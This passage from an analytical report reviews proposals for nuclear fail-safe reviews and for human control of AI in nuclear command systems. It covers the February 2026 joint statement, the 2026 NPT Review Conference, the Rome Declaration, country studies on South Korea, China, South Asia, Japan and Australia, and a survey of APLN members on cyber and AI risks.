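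These accounts come from the organisers, who want reviews to happen. The access to officials is evidence of Chinese interest, but the accounts record no Chinese decision to hold a review.

At a workshop with Americans in 2025, Pakistani participants held that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make fail-safe steps credible (NTI 2025). A second workshop, held online on 20 and 21 May 2026, included officials from both countries as well as outside experts, a format known as Track 1.5. Its participants considered how weaknesses might combine. In Pakistan, different institutions are responsible for the weapons and for the military's fissile material, and only a few people see the risks across the whole system from day to day. A flaw that looks harmless to each institution could be dangerous where their responsibilities meet. NTI's summary gives this as a reason for a system-wide review,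 which would remain secret and under Pakistani control.

Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, deputy director of the Lahore research centre that co-hosted the 2026 workshop, makes the case for reviews as a confidence-building measure in *Failsafe Reviews*, an APLN commentary that carries the usual disclaimer. Jaffery (2026) gives three reasons:

- A government can act alone, without first having to trust an adversary.
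- A review would show how well nuclear forces can withstand AI, cyber weapons and other new technologies.
- States without nuclear weapons would see that the nuclear powers take the risks seriously.

Jaffery also appeals to self-interest, since governments want their weapons to be available when they need them.

The first reason explains why a state could start easily, but not why a rival would feel safer afterwards. Jaffery argues that a Chinese review would somewhat ease American concern about China's lack of transparency, but would let each state decide whether to publish its findings. A secret review cannot reassure a rival, and announcing a review without its findings shows only that the government wants credit for it. The Pakistani objection is therefore sound when applied to reviews as a way to build confidence, but not as a way to prevent accidents, because a repaired fault protects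 both sides even if the rival never learns of it. A state could also publish something short of the findings, such as the review's scope, the reviewers' names and the number of recommendations it had carried out.

Frank O'Donnell, a senior research adviser at APLN, argued in a newspaper column summarised by APLN (2025) that fail-safe measures cannot replace direct high-level dialogue in preventing a catastrophic miscalculation. Even a sound command system can carry out an order based on a leader's mistaken belief about the enemy.

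### The statement of February 2026

On 13 February 2026, during the Munich Security Conference, APLN, the European Leadership Network, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, the Grandview Institution and NTI released a joint statement on fail-safe. The full text, in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon* (2026), has 75 signatories. Nine months after India and Pakistan had fought each other, its supporters included Lieutenant General Amit Sharma, who once commanded India's strategic forces, and General Jehangir Karamat, a founding member of APLN and former Pakistani army chief.

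The 2026 list covers the other nuclear powers unevenly, with 23 signatories under the United States, two under China, one person under both Russia and Greece, and none under Israel or North Korea. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, signed for the Euro-Atlantic group in 2021, but no former Russian minister appears on the 2026 list.

The signatories devote one sentence of the statement to AI, warning that building it into "attack warning systems, threat assessments, and decision-making processes" could increase the risk of nuclear use. They do not explain how, but APLN's press release, *At Munich Security Conference, Disarmament Advocates Urge Measures* (2026), adds that leaders might act on false or incomplete information. In the statement's next sentence, the signatories say that even non-state groups could now use cyberattacks to disrupt nuclear command and early warning.

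They mainly ask all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, a step that "could include" fail-safe reviews. They do not demand human control of launch decisions, although several governments had already pledged it. They also ask the P5 to "consider making" a joint statement in support of fail-safe at the NPT Review Conference that April. APLN's *Group Statement* (2026), the web page that carries the text, uses firmer language in its introduction, saying that the signatories "call for" reviews and "urge" the P5 to issue the joint statement. The original's cautious wording probably made it easier for people with ties to rival governments to sign.

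The statement's status is also less clear than that of APLN's earlier appeals. The heading attributes it to the five organisations, and APLN's chair, vice-chair and executive director all signed it. But APLN calls it a group statement, and the list of Asia-Pacific signatories has only 13 names, while APLN has over 170 members. The network's leaders backed the statement, but the list does not show that the membership agrees.

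### The Review Conference

The 2026 NPT Review Conference opened in New York on 27 April and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a paragraph on Iran a very important reason for the failure. The United States insisted on wording that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected that wording.

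The P5 do not appear to have issued the statement on fail-safe. Flatoff and Kimball record a joint statement of 21 May by only three of them, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, who encouraged all five to hold talks on strategic stability. China had already said it had "no interest" in the multilateral talks Washington was proposing. The organisers of the Beijing dialogue had foreseen a delay and had allowed in their plan for a P5 statement after the conference. But the signatories in 2026 were asking for something new from governments that could not agree to meet, whereas the 2021 appeal had repeated words that three of the leaders had just used.

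The first draft of the outcome document covered human control. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, many states supported that wording during the second week, and several thought the draft too weak on AI in nuclear command. The third revision replaced the call for "full and effective" human control at all times with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, Elbahtimy notes in *One Day To Go*. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that the final draft also lacked the earlier text on entanglement and on interference with command and control. Even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, the conference would not have agreed on any text about human control.

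Accounts differ on who was responsible. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. Flatoff and Kimball write that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the document, though they do not mention the passage on AI. Both could be true, since one government may have objected while the other four declined to defend the wording. Russia's objection would fit its position in December 2024, when it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law.

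States without nuclear weapons raised the subject again in December 2026, at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Associated Press reported that the treaty's 75 parties warned of AI in nuclear command and early warning and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control (*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting.

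### The Nobel laureates' assembly

Between the two conferences, more than 200 people attended the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War in Castel Gandolfo and Rome, from 14 to 16 July 2026. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them, along with nuclear specialists and religious leaders. APLN reported that four of its members took part: Manpreet Sethi, Melissa Parke, Tong Zhao and Tatsujiro Suzuki.

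The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) gives the formal title of the assembly's declaration as *Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. The declaration has circulated under several names, and "Rome Declaration" is a common short form. The assembly's participants adopted it, and APLN reported its members' attendance as an individual activity, so the declaration is not a position of the network.

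The declaration goes well beyond the February statement. Its adopters state that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that nuclear states "must" conduct fail-safe reviews. They also want an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They do not define "reckless", which governments would have to do before negotiating. States might disagree, for example, about whether AI that ranks incoming warnings is reckless or a safeguard against human error. Verification would be harder still, because inspectors would need access to some of the states' most closely guarded software.

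Nikita Gryazin, a European Leadership Network fellow who had signed the February statement, responded in the network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). Gryazin thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but would take time, and proposes quicker steps in parallel. States could voluntarily exchange their national principles for human control, notify each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agree on how to communicate about incidents involving AI. They could take these steps without agreeing on which uses are reckless, which a ban would require.

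### What the person in the loop sees

The main objection to pledges of human control is that AI can still determine what the person making the decision believes. Gryazin notes that Biden and Xi did not say how their commitment should work in practice.

A calculation with invented numbers makes the problem concrete. Suppose that, during a crisis, the chance of an attack being under way at a given moment is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is none. If it sounds, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a real attack:

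(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

If a second, independent system of the same quality also reports an attack, the probability rises to about 91%. But if the second report comes from software that has reanalysed the first system's data, it may add nothing, leaving the probability at 9%. The commander sees two confirmations in either case. Even with a human in the loop throughout, a commander who does not know where the second report came from could approve a launch when the probability of an attack is 9% rather than the apparent 91%.

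Even a vague pledge has some value because it rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it offers no protection in the example above.

Gryazin argues that human control requires, at a minimum, that decision-makers know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The first condition would prompt a commander who receives two reports to ask whether they are independent. The last condition is the hardest to meet. To protect decision time, Gryazin also wants states to take weapons off high alert, so that a launch takes longer to prepare. Sethi proposes physically separating the launch command from AI-assisted warning, which would stop a false assessment from turning into an order without human action.

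Fail-safe reviews could show whether a state meets these conditions. Gryazin wants reviewers to examine whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is clear and whether people can interrupt an automated process. Participants in the 2026 workshop with Pakistan recommended scenarios and red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker. Reviewers could, for instance, insert a false AI assessment into an exercise and count how many officers questioned it before the deadline. A government would learn more about its human control from the result than from any of the pledges, though its rivals would probably never see that result.

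## Country studies and a survey of members, 2026

Sethi's brief opened APLN's research programme, Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks. APLN's June newsletter, *Are Disruptive Technologies Reshaping the Asia-Pacific?* (2026), lists the programme's six subjects: military AI and command systems, hypersonic weapons, cyber weaknesses in nuclear infrastructure, early-warning satellites, conventional precision missiles and fail-safe reviews. Most of the programme's papers on AI deal with one country or one pair of rivals. Patil and Rawat had written about AI inside NC3, but the country studies are mainly about AI in conventional forces, and whether drones, surveillance networks and targeting software could start a nuclear crisis or speed one up.

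*AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026) explains why conventional forces matter to nuclear risk. Leaders who believe that an enemy can find and destroy their key forces may act early, even if their nuclear command system contains no AI. Conventional forces are also easier to study, because governments announce projects for them in budgets and strategies but disclose little about NC3. The papers rely heavily on such documents and on press reports, so they contain more information about what armed forces plan to buy than about how the equipment would perform in a crisis. All the authors write in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the network.

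### Finding an opponent's nuclear forces

Choi (2026) writes in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* that South Korea is adopting military AI under three pressures. The United States is due to hand over wartime operational control, the authority to command South Korean forces in a war, by a target date of 2028. South Korea also has fewer young people to recruit, and North Korea keeps improving its nuclear weapons and missiles.

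AI already analyses surveillance footage from the border with North Korea, where it assists or replaces sentries. South Korea's military is also adding automated decision support to the command system it shares with American forces, and hopes to have it working by 2029. On this schedule, South Korea would take command a year before the software was ready. The 2026 budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving is 142.7 billion won, four times the previous year's. The total defence research budget is 5.84 trillion won.

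The nuclear danger Choi describes comes from South Korea's "three-axis" plan against North Korean missiles. The first axis, the Kill Chain, would find and strike them, if necessary before launch, using AI to identify and track targets. The second would intercept missiles in flight, using AI to predict their paths and reduce false alarms. The third would retaliate on a massive scale, using AI to manage target lists and assess damage. If Pyongyang came to believe that the three axes together could destroy its arsenal, it might use nuclear weapons early. Zala described much the same fear in 2024 without mentioning AI.

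Choi also expects AI to strengthen deterrence, and thinks it is too early to say whether the technology favours attack or defence. The benefit and danger of using AI in the Kill Chain are hard to separate, because the plan deters North Korea by threatening the launchers it would need for retaliation. Any software that makes the plan more convincing to South Korea would also make North Korea more afraid of it. Software that filters out false alarms is easier to justify, since neither side gains from a response to an attack that is not happening.

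Chinese analysts have a similar fear of the United States. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) draws on Chinese military journals and newspapers, whose contributors worry that American AI-assisted surveillance could locate China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea. Improved American missile defences could then stop many of the missiles that survived a first strike. China is pursuing some of the same capabilities. Yuan cites a study which found that Beijing had placed sensors in the oceans and in space, aiming eventually to track American submarines worldwide.

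Despite these fears, Yuan finds general confidence among Chinese experts that strategic stability will last, because nuclear-armed states can harden, hide and duplicate their forces. Sethi similarly holds that no attacker can be sure of destroying everything. Yuan is less consistent about NC3. He states early in the brief that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into it, but later reports some consensus among Chinese experts that there is no clear sign that any state intends to apply AI to its nuclear weapons. Public information about China's own NC3 is scarce, so Yuan's sources are weak evidence of what the military has installed, though they are good evidence of what Chinese officers and scholars fear.

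An ally without nuclear weapons can add to the same fear. Australia is building a networked system of undersea surveillance, and its navy already uses uncrewed Bluebottle vessels that process sensor signals with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi (2026) imagines a Chinese naval commander watching Australian and allied surveillance during a crisis. The commander could hardly tell whether it was meant to defend against conventional attack or to follow the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. Turillazzi does not show that Australian sensors could find those submarines, but her argument depends only on China believing that they might.

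### Less time to decide

All the authors worry about speed, and Khan makes it central to her account of India and Pakistan. India set up a Defence AI Council in 2019 and has since connected automated air defences, AI-assisted surveillance and counter-drone systems. In its Golden Eagle exercise, completed in February 2026, Pakistan's air force practised AI-enabled operations with strike drones, cyber operations and electronic warfare. Khan writes that commanders might have only seconds to verify a threat in a fast exchange across the border.

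It can also be hard to tell who launched a drone. Each country can often identify the other's drone models, but launch sites may be hidden and armed proxies may be involved. In peacetime, that uncertainty lets a government deny responsibility and cause small incidents at little risk. During a crisis, the victim might blame the wrong party, and automated air defences might respond before anyone corrected the mistake.

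In the newspaper column *Nuclear Faultlines and South Korea's Choices*, Malik (2026) treats the fighting of May 2025 as proof that AI-enabled strikes and drones can outpace the political means of containing a conflict. Malik, who teaches in Islamabad, weakens the example by crediting the outcome largely to Pakistani restraint and third-party intervention, both political means that worked in time. Neither Malik nor Khan separates the effect of AI from that of fast missiles and short distances.

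*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026) treats the volatile situation in East Asia, more than AI, as the main problem. Japan has made only modest progress with military AI because of a cautious bureaucracy and shortages of recruits and software engineers. AI could still lower the threshold for armed clashes by letting forces act faster, and warning software might mistake an act of intimidation, which is common around Japan, for a real attack. But people would misjudge such acts even if AI only assisted them. Hinata-Yamaguchi argues that AI should be "the enabler, not the driver" of military readiness.

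Japan's government has since become more impatient. In September 2026 its defence ministry urged the armed forces to use more AI after studying the US-Israeli war with Iran, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry wanted to keep up with the speed of American decision-making and planned to reflect this in security documents due for revision by the end of the year. Pressure to speed up thus comes from an ally as well as rivals, so a promise of restraint by China or North Korea would not remove it.

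Turillazzi makes the fullest case that AI can calm a crisis. More accurate tracking of ships and aircraft could prevent an attack on the wrong target, and reliable supplies would give commanders less reason to strike early for fear of being cut off. But Malik expects instability wherever states compete to deploy military AI without agreed limits.

They differ partly because forces can use the time that software saves either to think longer or to strike sooner. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and software cuts the analysis from six minutes to one, the leader under attack has five more minutes to think. If a force instead uses those five minutes to strike sooner, its opponent has less time to explain an ambiguous move or back down. South Korea wants AI in the Kill Chain to shorten the decision to strike, so Malik's pessimism fits that case better.

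### Proposals for restraint

Khan proposes three steps for India and Pakistan that need no broad arms-control treaty:

- Both governments would publicly reaffirm human control over nuclear launches.
- They would open a dedicated channel for drone incidents, and their militaries would adopt "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences.
- They would agree informally not to use cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command and control.

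The first step would change little, because India had already promised human control in February 2026 and Pakistan had endorsed the Seoul summit text. The air-defence rules would have a greater effect. Under Khan's version, crews would need a second confirmation before widening the range of targets during an ambiguous alert. They could still shoot at the first drone, so the rule would reduce protection less than a general delay would.

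Turillazzi wants a similar brake in Australian decision-support software, which she calls "decision advantage with brakes". In a crisis, the software would switch to a slow mode that required stronger evidence and displayed uncertainty. It would also record which model and assumptions had produced each important result. Because an adversary could not see the slow mode, Turillazzi also wants Australia to publish a short list of what it will not automate. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) also calls for thresholds that slow decisions. By then Australia's new defence strategy had committed about A$425 billion to military capability by 2035–36, with AI in almost every part of the budget and no matching growth in oversight.

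China set out its official position on 27 November 2025 in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-proliferation in the New Era*. According to Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, it was the first to give a chapter to security in outer space, cyberspace and AI. Yuan quotes its passage on military AI, which requires people to bear ultimate responsibility and all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control. Like the Biden–Xi formula, this wording does not specify how far software may shape the advice leaders receive.

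Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees the white paper as a sign that China will be more active in arms control for new technologies. Jiang reports Beijing's view that the threat comes from the unilateralism of certain countries and not from the technologies themselves. The main example is Starlink, the American commercial satellite network, which Chinese strategists fear could quickly take on military tasks in a crisis. Yuan is more doubtful about Beijing's intentions. China promotes rules for military AI at the United Nations but has declined to join declarations from international summits on the subject. The United States also stayed out of one in February 2026. Yuan cites some analysts who think Beijing wants to keep as much freedom as possible to compete with Washington.

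Jiang's eight proposals for the two governments are the most detailed in the programme. Under them, the leaders would reaffirm human control, and officials would compare what each side means by it. The governments would keep nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles out of the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and later seek a worldwide ban. China would discuss AI risks with Pakistan, and the United States would do so with India. Jiang also mentions a Chinese argument that a no-first-use policy reduces the pressure on NC3, because a state that waits to be attacked has less to decide in the first minutes.

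A promise not to attack AI systems inside each other's NC3 would be harder to carry out. Jiang acknowledges that parts of NC3 may be scattered across civilian and dual-use networks. Neither side can deliberately spare a computer it does not know is part of the other's nuclear command, and a list of such computers would also identify targets. The two governments might begin with a few sites that both already recognise.

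Yuan would go further and wants binding agreements barring AI in NC3 from any role in decisions on nuclear use. Read literally, this would forbid software that suggests responses to a leader. Sethi thought only that states might forbid such software, and Patil and Rawat would allow it.

Malik and Choi both look to South Korea for leadership on regional norms. Malik argues that existing forums are inadequate. The Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia has neither the members nor the mandate, forums centred on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) avoid confrontation by design, and talks between the United States and China leave out countries such as South Korea. South Korea has an advanced AI industry, close alliances and a direct stake in preventing war. Choi hopes that international standards will put indirect pressure on North Korea to accept basic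 safety rules.

South Korea's position is also a handicap. China did not endorse the text of the summit that South Korea hosted in 2024, and neither author explains why North Korea would accept rules from a government that is automating the search for North Korean launchers. South Korea's case would be stronger if it first limited its own systems, for instance by promising that software would never order a strike on a suspected nuclear launcher. Choi proposes that South Korea start with the United States, through shared safeguards for the allied command.

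### What members said about cyber threats and AI

APLN sent a questionnaire to about 150 members in January 2026 and had 46 valid replies by March, a response rate of 31%. The respondents came from at least 15 countries. APLN (2026) published the results on 24 April, three days before the NPT Review Conference opened. Members rated the impact of several technologies. The numbers of people given below are calculated from the published percentages.

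| Technology | Negative or very negative | Very negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities against NC3 | 91% (42 people) | 52% (24) |
| Hypersonic delivery | 91% (42) | 15% (7) |
| Autonomous weapons | 74% (34) | – |
| AI in military decision-making | 70% (32) | 26% (12) |

Just as many members rated hypersonic weapons negatively as cyber threats, so cyber threats stand out more for how strongly members were concerned than for how many were. Ten more members rated cyber threats negatively than AI. Because the same members rated both, at least ten rated cyber threats negatively but not AI. If members who rated the two differently had been equally likely to lean either way, a gap this large would arise at most about 3% of the time, so the difference among those who replied is probably not due to chance.

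The finding on cyber threats may not hold for the whole membership, because members chose whether to reply. The 42 negative ratings establish only that between 28% and 97% of the 150 members share that view, depending on what the others think. APLN calls the results an informed barometer of elite opinion and not statistically representative. It also writes that many respondents have direct experience of nuclear command systems. This is hard to reconcile with a group that included two generals, ten ambassadors and eight professors, especially as few of the network's 24 countries have nuclear weapons.

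The headline of APLN's press release, *Cyber attacks on command and control infrastructure greatest nuclear risk, expert survey* (2026), overstates the result, because members compared cyber threats with other technologies, not with every nuclear danger. In a separate question, members ranked seven policy issues, and 37% put the resumption of nuclear testing first, while 24% chose the absence of arms-control agreements. Joel Petersson Ivre, who ran the survey, suggests in the release that members may see AI as serious but not urgent. This is a guess, because members rated AI's impact but not its urgency.

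The categories also overlap, as Petersson Ivre acknowledges. Khan notes that AI can speed up the search for software weaknesses and improve methods of deception, so a member worried about AI-assisted hacking could reasonably have recorded that under cyber threats. The questionnaire's AI item was about military decision-making and did not single out AI in NC3. Members also replied months before Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses in internet cryptography, news that might have changed some answers.

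The members were also divided over regional institutions, with 54% preferring new approaches to reducing risk and 46% preferring to strengthen existing ones, a difference of four people. The ASEAN Regional Forum was the most popular choice among those who preferred existing institutions, but one former diplomat expected it to remain ineffective. Malik's proposal therefore has an audience among the members, but no particular design has majority support. APLN planned a second survey for October 2026, but as of late November the programme's list of publications did not include one.

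### How a cyber incident could escalate

APLN's list *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks* also includes Fei Su's paper *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus And Escalation Pathways*, on how cyber incidents could undermine nuclear stability and how states could reduce the danger. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026), a journal article from outside the network, distinguishes three ways cyber operations could lead to escalation or accidental nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, a government might knowingly use nuclear weapons because it expected to lose control of them. Inadvertent escalation could begin if the victim of an intrusion meant only for spying took it for preparation for a first strike. Accidental use could follow if an attack caused a fault in a weapon or its controls.

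Schneider thinks the greatest danger of escalation comes from attacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decisions. Officers know they are missing information when an intruder shuts down a sensor, but if the intruder changes its readings instead, they may be confident in a false picture. Jiang, like Patil and Rawat, describes the same danger for AI systems.

Schneider draws attention to highly centralised hubs for command or information processing, which make a network more efficient. Choi fears that such a hub could become a liability for South Korea. If losing one hub could paralyse the whole command system, Seoul or Washington might take even a limited attack on it as the start of a much larger one and respond accordingly. South Korea could reduce that risk by keeping separate backup systems, but it would lose some of the speed it is buying AI to gain.
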